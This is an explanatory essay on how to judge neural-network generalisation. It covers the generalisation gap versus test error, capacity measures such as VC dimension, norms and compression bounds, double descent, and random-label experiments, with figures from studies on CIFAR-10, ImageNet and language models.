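# Controlling for model capacity and data type when judging how well a neural network generalises

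## What does it mean to say that a neural network generalises well?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, engineers fit the weights to a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct answer, or label. They then use the network on inputs outside that set. Generalisation means success on those new inputs, and much of machine learning theory concerns when to expect it.

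A common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them, the training set, and hold back the other 10,000 as a test set. The network's architecture is its fixed design, which consists of its layers, connections and activation functions (the non-linear functions at each unit's output). The weights start at random values. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then takes a small batch of training images and computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through the training set is an epoch. The aim is to approximate the target function, the true rule from inputs to labels.

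*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the usual formal setup. Training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A learning algorithm *A* takes a training sample *S* and returns a single function, *A(S)*. The training error is the share of *S* that this function gets wrong, and the test error is the probability that it gets a fresh draw wrong. Nobody can compute that probability without knowing the distribution, so researchers estimate it on the test set. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), people who conflate the estimate with the true probability can miss noise in the test set, repeated use of the same data, and a shift in the distribution.

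The assumption that training and test data come from a single distribution does not cover every test. If a network trains only on sequences of up to 16 symbols, a sequence of 100 symbols lies entirely outside the training distribution. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) treats success on such longer sequences as a different concept of generalisation, to which the statistical guarantees do not apply.

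### The procedure and the function it returns

The notation *A(S)* distinguishes the learning procedure from the function it produces, a distinction that everyday language often blurs. SGD uses random starting weights and a random batch order, so two runs on the same data produce different functions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, ran one CIFAR-10 recipe 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Mean test accuracy was 94.42%, and the most and least accurate runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

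To test whether the lucky networks were really better, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so most of the spread came from which images happened to be in the test set. Jordan estimated the standard deviation of the true error between runs at about 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 points on the test set. For this training recipe, it therefore hardly matters whether a claim is about the procedure or about one network.

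For other training recipes, the true error varies a lot between runs. Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, a thousand times on a paraphrase-detection task, and the estimated standard deviation of the true error was 2.08 points. With that much variation, one run could produce a network that generalises well and the next could fail to. Jordan used the same training set for every run, and changing the sample of examples would add more variation. Statisticians therefore separate the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error over possible training sets, a distinction central to *Cross-validation* (2021).

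### A small gap or a low error

Papers use "generalises well" in two senses. In one, the network has a small generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. In the other, it has a low test error. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

test error = training error + generalisation gap

A classifier that answers "cat" to every image, on ten classes of equal size, is wrong on 90% of the training images and about 90% of new ones, so the gap between its training and test error is close to zero. An interpolating model, which fits its training data with zero error, has a gap of 5 points if it gets 5% of new images wrong. The classifier that always answers "cat" therefore has the smaller gap, even though its test error is about 85 points higher.

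An untrained network is a real counterpart of the useless classifier. Jordan also tested randomly initialised networks before training, and they averaged 10% accuracy. The training images were no easier for these networks than new ones, because the networks had not yet been trained on them. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the untrained network as its example of a small gap with a large error.

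Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. That paper uses "generalization error" for the error on unseen data, while *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that the term sometimes refers to the gap between training error and error on unseen data. Sterkenburg and colleagues use "good generalization" for a small gap, and point out that the gap doesn't show how low either error is. Theorists use the term this way because the classical results bound the gap, and a bound on the gap plus a low training error gives a low test error. This becomes a problem when a reader mistakes a result about the gap for a result about accuracy.

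The two senses coincide for interpolating models, because the training error is zero and the gap therefore equals the test error. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) observed in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* that the arithmetic above then explains nothing, since it reduces to "test error = 0 + test error". A perfect fit to the training data is also not evidence that a model generalises well or badly. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (2019) proves that the same architecture can hold two interpolating predictors, one that learns under essentially any data distribution and one that fails as badly as possible.

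### What a claim has to fix

Even a plain test error depends on more than the architecture. The thesis to be tested is that "generalises well" states a relation between five things: an architecture of a given size, a training procedure, a data source, a sample size and an error measure. Jordan's main experiment shows how specifying all five makes the vague sentence "this network generalises well" precise.

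| Item | Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment |
|---|---|
| Architecture and size | A nine-layer ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) |
| Training procedure | SGD for 64 epochs in batches of 500; learning rate 0.5, falling to zero; momentum 0.9; weight decay 0.0005; random flips, small shifts and blanked-out squares |
| Data source | CIFAR-10 photographs with their correct labels |
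| Sample size | 50,000 training images |
| Error measure | Share of the 10,000 test images misclassified, averaged over 60,000 runs |

Given all of this, anyone with the hardware can check the claim that the procedure has an error of 5.58%.

Changing one item at a time shows how much each can matter. When Jordan removed the random alterations to the training images, mean accuracy fell to about 87.5%. Keeping the alterations but discarding 80% of the training images lowered it to about the same figure. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with and without a penalty on large weights. Removing the penalty raised training accuracy from 80.7% to 85.6% but lowered test accuracy from 76.4% to 70.3%, so the gap between them grew from about 4 points to about 15 with no change in architecture.

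Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, kept a ResNet-50 and its training settings fixed and changed the dataset. As they added training examples, the error fell fastest on MNIST (handwritten digits), more slowly on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and slowest on CIFAR-10. The rate at which a ResNet-50 improves with more data therefore depends on the dataset. In the extreme case of random labels, large networks can fit the data even though the labels contain nothing to learn.

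The error measure is the item people most often leave out. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a language model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned for many epochs on worked examples of long reasoning. Over those epochs, loss on held-out examples of the same kind rose substantially, the textbook sign of overfitting, but accuracy on the reasoning tasks kept improving. Whether the model generalised better or worse with more training therefore depends on which of the two measures one uses.

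A claim that a network generalises well should specify the setting it is based on, because how far it holds in other settings is an empirical question that nobody can investigate without knowing the original one. One could object that five conditions are too many for everyday use, and some claims do carry over from one setting to another. Zhang and Louis remark that, to a first approximation, the performance of deep networks is robust to modest changes in size, optimiser and other settings. Nakkiran and colleagues noted that one architecture, ResNet-101, was competitive both on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and on a billion images from Instagram.

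### Inductive bias

Training data alone do not determine what a network should output for new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that, with *C* classes and a test set *T*, there are *C* to the power |*T*| ways to label the test set, all compatible with a perfect fit to the training set. For CIFAR-10 there are 10 to the power 10,000 labellings, of which exactly one is correct and nearly all have error rates close to 90%. If a network can represent most of these functions and still arrives at one with few errors, something other than the data must be guiding it.

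That something is its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). "Prefer" here means only that the learning procedure returns some functions more often than others.

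An inductive bias can be a hard restriction, which rules out some functions whatever the data. Convolutional networks are the usual example. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes how to make one from a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, by deleting most of the connections and making the rest share weights. The same small filter then runs over every part of the image, which makes it hard for the network to treat a cat in the left corner very differently from a cat in the right corner.

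A soft preference keeps every function available but penalises some of them. Wilson's running example is a high-order polynomial, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$, whose training loss includes the penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, which grows with the order *j*. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit perfectly, and the penalty favours the straight line. If the data follow a more complex curve, the model can still use the higher-order terms to fit it. In Wilson's tests on three regression problems, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size.

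Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, that the hard limits on what a large network can represent matter less than the soft constraints within those limits. But removing a restriction is safe only if a suitable preference replaces it, as an experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues shows. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that could represent every function the convolutional network could. Both reached nearly zero training error on 50,000 CIFAR-like images, but the convolutional network had a much lower test error.

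### Models with almost no gap

For some years, the gap between training and test loss was hardly worth reporting for large language models, because developers mostly trained them in about one pass over an enormous body of text. In a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch before the weights change is already a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. Xiao (2024) found that training and test curves stayed together throughout such runs, even after a 500-fold increase in model size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the gap that shrinks as models grow, provided the data grow in proportion.

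A model trained in one pass over its data generalises well in the sense that the gap between its training and test loss is small, but this is almost no evidence that the model is good, because a bad model trained the same way also has a small gap. The more interesting claims are about how low the test loss is, or how well the model does on tasks unlike its training text. Claims about unlike tasks no longer assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

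Nakkiran and colleagues had already shown by experiment that a network can have a large generalisation gap without a much higher test error. They trained networks for 100 epochs on 50,000 synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and trained the same networks for equally many steps on 5 million such images, each used once. Many of the networks trained on repeated images had a large gap between training and test error, but their test errors were similar to those of the networks that saw each image once. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the two test errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. This comparison used "soft" error, which counts the probability a network assigns to wrong labels.

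Single-pass training is also becoming less typical, as developers run short of fresh text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the makers of the OLMo-3 models allowed four to seven passes over some of their data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights and a fixed pool of a billion tokens (word fragments) performed best after 20 passes, or after 32 with settings chosen for repetition. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) studies how performance on new text deteriorates when such training goes on too long, and finds that averaging the outputs of several models delays the decline. Because repetition brings back the gap between performance on training text and on new text, a claim about how well a language model generalises now has to include the number of passes.

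### Why at all, and why better

Mingard and colleagues separate two questions about generalisation that people often mix up. The first is why networks flexible enough to fit almost anything generalise at all. The second is why some networks that already generalise reasonably well do better than others. Practitioners spend most of their effort on the second question, through changes of architecture, tuning and data augmentation (random alterations to the training inputs).

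By Jordan's figures, a learner that picked at random among all the functions fitting the CIFAR-10 training set would have a test error of about 90%. The nine-layer ResNet had an error of about 12.5% without augmentation and 5.58% with it. The drop from 90% to 12.5% concerns why networks generalise at all, and the drop from 12.5% to 5.58% concerns why one network generalises better than another.

Explaining why neural networks generalise at all does not necessarily explain why one generalises better than another. If nearly all common architectures share some preference among functions, that preference could explain why they all beat chance. But because they share it, it could not by itself explain why a convolutional network beats a fully connected one on photographs. Similarly, a careful comparison of two architectures may establish which is better on a given task without explaining why either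 works.

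## How is model capacity measured, and is counting parameters enough?

A model too rigid to memorise its training data should do about as well on new data as on the training data. A straight line cannot follow the noise in a thousand scattered points, so its error on those points is probably close to its error on new ones. Statistical learning theory formalises this intuition in theorems that use capacity, which is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. For a neural network, the class *H* contains every function that the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. Capacity is a property of this whole class, not of any one trained network.

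### Shattering and uniform convergence

For problems with two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A set of *k* inputs can be labelled in 2 to the power *k* ways. A class of functions shatters the set if, for every one of these labellings, it contains a function that produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

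Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a linear classifier is a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. Three points can be labelled good or bad in eight ways, and if the points are not in a row, some line produces each labelling. With four points at the corners of a square, no line separates the two diagonal pairs. Every other arrangement of four points also has a labelling that no line can produce. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore 3, the largest number of points for which lines can produce every labelling. Quadratic curves have a higher VC dimension, and polynomials of unlimited degree have an infinite one. For problems with more than two labels, such as CIFAR-10, theorists use a generalisation called the Natarajan dimension.

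Capacity matters because it determines whether a class of functions has a property called uniform convergence. A class has this property if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size *m* at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. The required *m* depends on ε and δ but not on the distribution of the data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has this property if and only if its capacity is finite.

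The theorem holds for every function in the class at once and for every data distribution, so it can be applied without analysing SGD or knowing anything about photographs or text. But the bounds are loose because they have to hold even for the least favourable distribution.

### The bound in numbers

The simplest version applies to a class with finitely many functions. For one function chosen before anyone looks at the data, the training error is an average of *m* independent outcomes, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this average misses the true error by more than ε to $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. But training chooses its function after looking at the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all |*H*| functions together. The probability that at least one of them misses is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, $2|H|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this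 equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Terms of this form still appear in current research, for example in the bound for language models in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026).

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so every real network belongs to a finite class. With *W* weights of 32 bits each, |*H*| is at most 2 to the power 32*W*, and ln|*H*| is at most about 22.2*W*. For 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these limits:

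| Number of weights | ln\|*H*\| (at most) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 244 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2,218 | 0.15 |
| 4,500 | 99,800 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 22.2 million | 14.9 |

With 100 weights, the bound limits the gap between test error and training error to about 15 percentage points, which is a modest guarantee. At about 4,500 weights, the limit reaches 100 percentage points. Two error rates can never differ by more than that, so from there onwards the bound is true of any network, and theorists call it vacuous. A network with a million weights would need about 4.4 billion training images to bring the limit down to 5 percentage points.

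The bound is still vacuous if the VC dimension replaces ln|*H*|. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, cite a result that the VC dimension of networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) grows roughly as the depth times the number of weights. For image networks with millions of weights, that is far more than the number of training images. A vacuous bound means only that the size of the class cannot be the reason why the gap is small, and is not evidence that the gap is large.

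### One parameter can fit anything

Both calculations tie capacity to the number of weights, and people often treat capacity and parameter count as the same thing. A standard counterexample, which Sterkenburg and colleagues take from Vapnik, is the family of classifiers that label an input *x* positive where sin(α*x*) is above zero and negative where it is below. This family has a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

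The proof constructs α for any number of inputs from the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. α starts at π, and each input $10^{-i}$ that should be negative adds $10^i\pi$ to it. For example, if only 0.01 should be negative among the first three inputs, then α = 101π. The three sines are then sin(10.1π), which is positive, sin(1.01π), which is negative, and sin(0.101π), which is positive. The same construction works for any labelling of any number of these inputs, so the family shatters sets of every size.

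The trick depends on unlimited precision, because α needs more digits for each additional input. If α had only 32 bits, the family would contain at most 2 to the power 32 functions and could shatter at most 32 inputs. The amount of information in the parameters therefore matters more than their number. The bounds for language models below use the same idea.

Parameter counts are a poor guide in practice too. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained seven networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without augmentation or weight decay. Four of them show the pattern:

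| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 5,000 images | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 50,000 images | CIFAR-100 accuracy, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.1 | 43.3% | 54.7% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 64.0% | 85.6% | 60.0% |
| AlexNet | 35.9 | 55.7% | 76.5% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 | 59.1% | 86.4% | 57.9% |

Zhouluo used one random seed and reported the best test accuracy of any epoch, so a difference of a point or two means little. But AlexNet, an older convolutional design, has three times as many weights as ResNet-18 and was nine points less accurate on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which is too large a gap for the seed to explain. The fully connected network has the fewest weights and generalised badly, even though it had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training images with more than 97.5% accuracy.

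### Effective capacity and the size of the weights

Nominal capacity covers every function the architecture can compute, while effective capacity covers only the functions that training reaches. Effective capacity is also large, because the same networks trained in the same way with SGD can fit random labels. This weakens one defence of the classical explanation, which is that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of the class, for which a bound might be tight.

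Neyshabur and colleagues examined a more refined proposal, which uses a complexity measure to assign a number to each individual function and considers only the functions that score below some threshold. This smaller class may have a low capacity even if the whole class does not. If training on real data also tends to produce functions in the smaller class, the classical theory applies to them. The difficulty is finding a measure that meets both conditions.

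The obvious candidate for measuring capacity is a norm, meaning some overall size of the weights. A norm alone is meaningless for a classifier, because dividing all the weights of a simple ReLU network by ten shrinks the norm without changing any classification. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore measured norms relative to the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. One version multiplies the layers' norms together, another (the path norm) adds up the products of the weights along every route from input to output, and a third (the spectral version) uses the most that each layer can stretch its input. They also tested sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed in the worst direction.

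The norms did well in some experiments. They were higher for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on correct ones. In another experiment, the researchers added varying numbers of wrongly labelled images to 10,000 correctly labelled ones and trained networks to fit them all. Every network had zero error on the 10,000 correct examples, but those that had also fitted more wrong labels had higher test error and higher norms. Sharpness alone was a poor guide in both experiments, although it did better when combined with a norm.

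Network width was harder to explain, and none of the measures accounted for the benefit of very wide networks. On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden units could fit the training data, but test error kept falling as the number of units increased. The norm measures also fell up to 128 units. Beyond that, some rose, and the bounds based on the others include the number of hidden units as a separate factor, which cancels the improvement.

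### Double descent

According to the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as capacity grows. Small model classes underfit because they contain no good function, and large ones overfit because they can fit the noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the point where the model fits the training data perfectly and found that test error fell again. They named this shape double descent. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) traces the first observation of it in neural networks to 1996.

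A clear example is a model built from *N* random features and trained on *n* examples. Each feature is a fixed random wave over the input, and training sets only its coefficient, or how much of it to add to the total. As long as *N* is much smaller than *n*, adding features lowers both training and test error. As *N* approaches *n*, the model has barely enough features to fit every example, and it can only do so by giving very large coefficients to waves that have little to do with the data.

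When the number of features equals the number of training examples (*N* = *n*), there is typically only one way to fit all the examples, even if the resulting function varies wildly between them. With 10,000 MNIST training images, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability.

Once the number of features *N* exceeds the number of data points *n*, infinitely many settings of the coefficients fit the data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest norm. With more features there are more perfect fits to choose from, so the smallest norm goes down and the function becomes smoother. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, the fitted curve had a norm of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. On MNIST, test error fell below the minimum of the original U-shaped curve and was lowest in the limit of infinitely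 many features.

A fully connected network with one hidden layer behaved similarly. With 4,000 MNIST images in ten classes, the peak came at about 40,000 weights (images times classes), or about 50 hidden units. By the same arithmetic, the peak for ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, would come at about a billion weights. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller than that, so Belkin and colleagues thought the ordinary U-shaped curve described them better.

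The peak moves with the number of examples, so the same model can be on either side of it. Zhouluo fitted a polynomial of degree 100 to noisy samples of a smooth curve. The mean squared test error was 20.64 with 50 samples and 0.095 with 150.

Belkin and colleagues measured capacity by the number of parameters, so the second descent is a finding about parameter counts. It does not contradict Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem, whose guarantee covers only small classes. According to Belkin and colleagues, the extra parameters help only because the fitting procedure favours small norms and because smooth functions suit these datasets.

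### Does the U come back?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, objected to the horizontal axis of these plots. They re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that in each one the way parameters were added changed exactly where the second descent began.

The easiest case is the decision tree, which divides the inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training label within each leaf. In the original experiment, the researchers increased the number of parameters by adding leaves to one tree until it could grow no further, then by averaging over more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves when the number of trees was fixed, and it only fell as they added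 trees of a fixed size. They could move or remove the peak in error by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier or later. Boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, gave the same result.

In linear regression on random features, adding features has a different effect once they outnumber the *n* training examples. Curth and colleagues proved that the smallest-norm solution is then identical to an ordinary regression on *n* directions, which can be extracted from the inputs without using the labels. The number of coefficients fitted to the labels therefore stops growing at *n*, and additional features only improve the directions. By alternating between adding fitted directions and adding spare features, the researchers could produce as many peaks in test error as they liked.

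They then proposed a better count. All three methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. For a set of inputs $I_0$, the effective number of parameters is

$$p = \frac{n}{|I_0|}\sum_{x \in I_0}\sum_i s_i(x)^2$$

For a method that averages the labels of the *k* nearest training examples, each label has weight 1/*k*, so the formula gives *p* = *n*/*k*. With 10,000 training examples, copying the nearest example's label uses 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging 100 labels uses 100. In ordinary linear regression with fewer features than examples, *p* on the training inputs equals the actual number of parameters.

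On the training inputs, an interpolating linear regression returns each example's own label, so the effective number of parameters, *p*, stays at *n*, the number of training examples. On test inputs, *p* declines once the model grows past the size at which test error peaked, because averaging more trees or adding more features spreads each prediction over more training labels. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against *p* on test inputs, the double descent curve became U-shaped in all three cases.

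I take this as strong evidence against using raw parameter counts for those three methods. The replacement measure describes how a fitted model behaves on particular inputs, so unlike capacity in the VC sense, it isn't defined for a class of models before training. Curth and colleagues deliberately excluded deep networks and left open for future work whether deep double descent also comes from mixing up two axes.

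### Measures as predictors

A complexity measure can be useful without giving a tight bound if it reliably ranks networks by how well they generalise. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures did this. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped each run at the same training loss, because otherwise differences in training loss would have predicted the generalisation gap.

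A measure is right about a pair of networks if it gives the higher value to the one with the larger generalisation gap. Its score is the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and −1 is always wrong. Jiang and colleagues compared only networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, then averaged the scores over all seven hyperparameters. They calculated that a measure that reflected only depth would score 0.362 if all networks were compared with each other, but 0.11 under this stricter rule.

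| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Spectral norm bound | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.341 |
| Number of weights | −0.154 |
| VC dimension bound | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.516 |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random noise (standard deviation 0.02) | 0.487 |

The number of weights predicted generalisation worse than guessing. Only changes in depth or width alter the number of weights in these networks, and its score when depth changed was −0.909 because deeper networks nearly always had the smaller generalisation gap. The best measure in the table is based on the largest perturbation, in proportion to each weight, that keeps the training error below 10%. Networks that tolerate more perturbation are considered simpler. The study led to a public contest, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020),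 in which entrants submitted their own measures.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, accepted controlled comparisons but rejected averaging the results. They argued that a measure that stands for a theory of why networks generalise should not fail completely under any ordinary change of settings, and that an average can hide such failures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. Each test compared two settings that differed in one respect, with ten random seeds per setting, and they discarded tests where the difference in the generalisation gap was within the noise. This gave about 1.6 million comparisons for 24 measures.

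Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction for all seeds in at least one test. Most did well when only the number of training examples changed, although some norm-based bounds increased with more data while the actual gap shrank. Many measures failed most of the tests in which depth changed. Only 328 of the 4,000 width tests showed a difference larger than the noise, because all the networks were already big enough. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such noise, so some of their scores for width may reflect chance.

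Dziugaite and colleagues set a strict standard, under which one bad test out of thousands is enough for a measure to fail. Their results also do not apply exactly to the earlier study, because most of its networks used dropout and theirs did not. But even some of their average scores were poor. When depth changed on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than a coin flip. Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well, so testing a different set of networks was enough to reverse the result.

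More recent work supports this conclusion. Zhang and Louis found that a small change to the learning rate, or a switch between variants of SGD, could reverse the trend of the path norm as the training set grew, while the network's performance hardly changed. They also examined a PAC-Bayes measure, which compares the trained weights with a distribution fixed before training. It was less sensitive to such changes, but it completely failed to distinguish easy datasets from hard ones. They contrast these measures with a bound based on the functions an architecture tends to produce before training, which does reflect how hard the dataset is.

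### Bounds from compression

The finite-class bound treats all functions in the class alike. To make it depend on the function that training finds, we assign each function *h* a probability *P(h)* before seeing the data, and replace ln|*H*| in the formula with ln(1/*P(h)*). Finzi and colleagues start from this version. If all functions are equally probable, it reduces to essentially the old bound. If the probabilities favour functions with short descriptions, ln(1/*P(h)*) is about 0.69 times the description length in bits. A million-weight network that compresses to 3,200 bits would get the same guarantee as the hundred-weight network above, about 0.15.

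Researchers have therefore tried to compress trained networks as far as possible. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this work from Arora and colleagues in 2018 to Lotfi and colleagues, who extended the method in 2024 to the kind of loss that language models use. The first non-vacuous bounds for large language models used whole documents as the independent examples. Because these models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, the method required compression by a factor of more than 100, which ruined the models' performance.

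The bound of Finzi and colleagues counts tokens instead. Training makes the best use of a given amount of computing power at about 20 tokens per weight, whatever the model's size. At that ratio, a model with weights rounded to three or four bits each has a short description compared with the data. In their worked example, with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing at random among all tokens would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is loose but informative. Tests on the Pythia family of open models, rounded to four bits, confirmed that the bound improves with model size.

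This guarantee covers only next-token prediction in contexts like those of the training text, not entire new documents or the quality of what a model writes. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that they can show that these models have low complexity but cannot explain why.

Even with rounding, the description still grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) removes that dependence by describing how to train the model. A "student" model generates candidate batches of training data from its own current predictions. A "teacher" model, which has learned from real data, selects one batch so that it resembles a sample from the teacher, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the same starting point and random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to record which one the teacher selected. That record takes almost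 no space when the teacher's and student's predictions already match.

The resulting descriptions take up about one bit per weight for language models at the efficient ratio of data to size, and fewer as the models grow. When Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same loss, the descriptions got shorter as the number of weights rose by a factor of about a hundred. With training data fixed at two billion tokens, the bound on test loss improved with model size, as did the true test loss. A parameter count would have ranked these models in the opposite order.

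The bound applies to the student, an approximate copy of a normally trained model, and computing it requires running the whole teacher-student process. The bound correctly predicts that repeating data eventually leads to overfitting, but it seems to put the turning point too early. For a pool of 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, whereas the 1.5-billion-weight model in the repeated-data experiments described earlier kept improving for 20 passes, though with a larger pool.

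Unlike the VC dimension, the length of these descriptions depends on the training data. Qiu and colleagues trained models for one pass on five billion tokens of several kinds of data. The descriptions were very short for both random strings and endlessly repeating strings, considerably longer for images, and longest for text.

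## Why can generalisation not be judged without naming the data?

An architecture has the same capacity whatever labels its training images have, but its test error can rise from 14% to 90% when only the labels change. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks twice on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, once with the correct labels and once with each image's label drawn at random from the ten classes, which left no pattern to learn. They kept the architecture, size, optimiser and training settings the same. The runs below used neither data augmentation nor weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

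| Network | Weights (millions) | Training error, random labels | Test error, correct labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 0% | 14.25% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 0.18% | 23.93% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 0% | 47.61% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 0.66% | 49.49% | 89.39% |

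All four networks fitted the correct labels perfectly. They fitted random labels almost as well, but after that training they did no better than guessing on test images. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about 1.3 million random labels in a thousand classes without any retuning. It got 0.11% of the test images right, where guessing gives 0.1%. When trained on correct labels, it got 59.8% right.

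Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random pixels, and the networks fitted those too. In another experiment, they randomised only some of the labels. The networks still reached zero training error, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks were therefore learning the signal that remained in the labels and memorising the random ones.

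### Why capacity cannot explain both results

A bound based on uniform convergence must hold for every data source, including one that pairs CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. Every classifier has a true error of 90% on that source, and the Inception network had a training error of zero, so its generalisation gap was 90 points. Any valid bound for this network with 50,000 training images must therefore be at least about 90 points. The same bound applies when the labels are correct and the gap is only 14 points, so it cannot explain why that gap is so small.

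Rademacher complexity measures a model class's capacity by how closely the class can match random labels on a given set of inputs, averaged over many random labellings. Zhang and colleagues' experiment measures this almost directly. Their networks fit random labels perfectly, so they argued that the measure should be close to its maximum of 1, at which the resulting bound on generalisation error is useless.

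Low effective capacity cannot explain both results either. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if SGD reached only a small part of the class, the gap between training and test error would be small on random labels too, so the training error would be close to 90% rather than zero.

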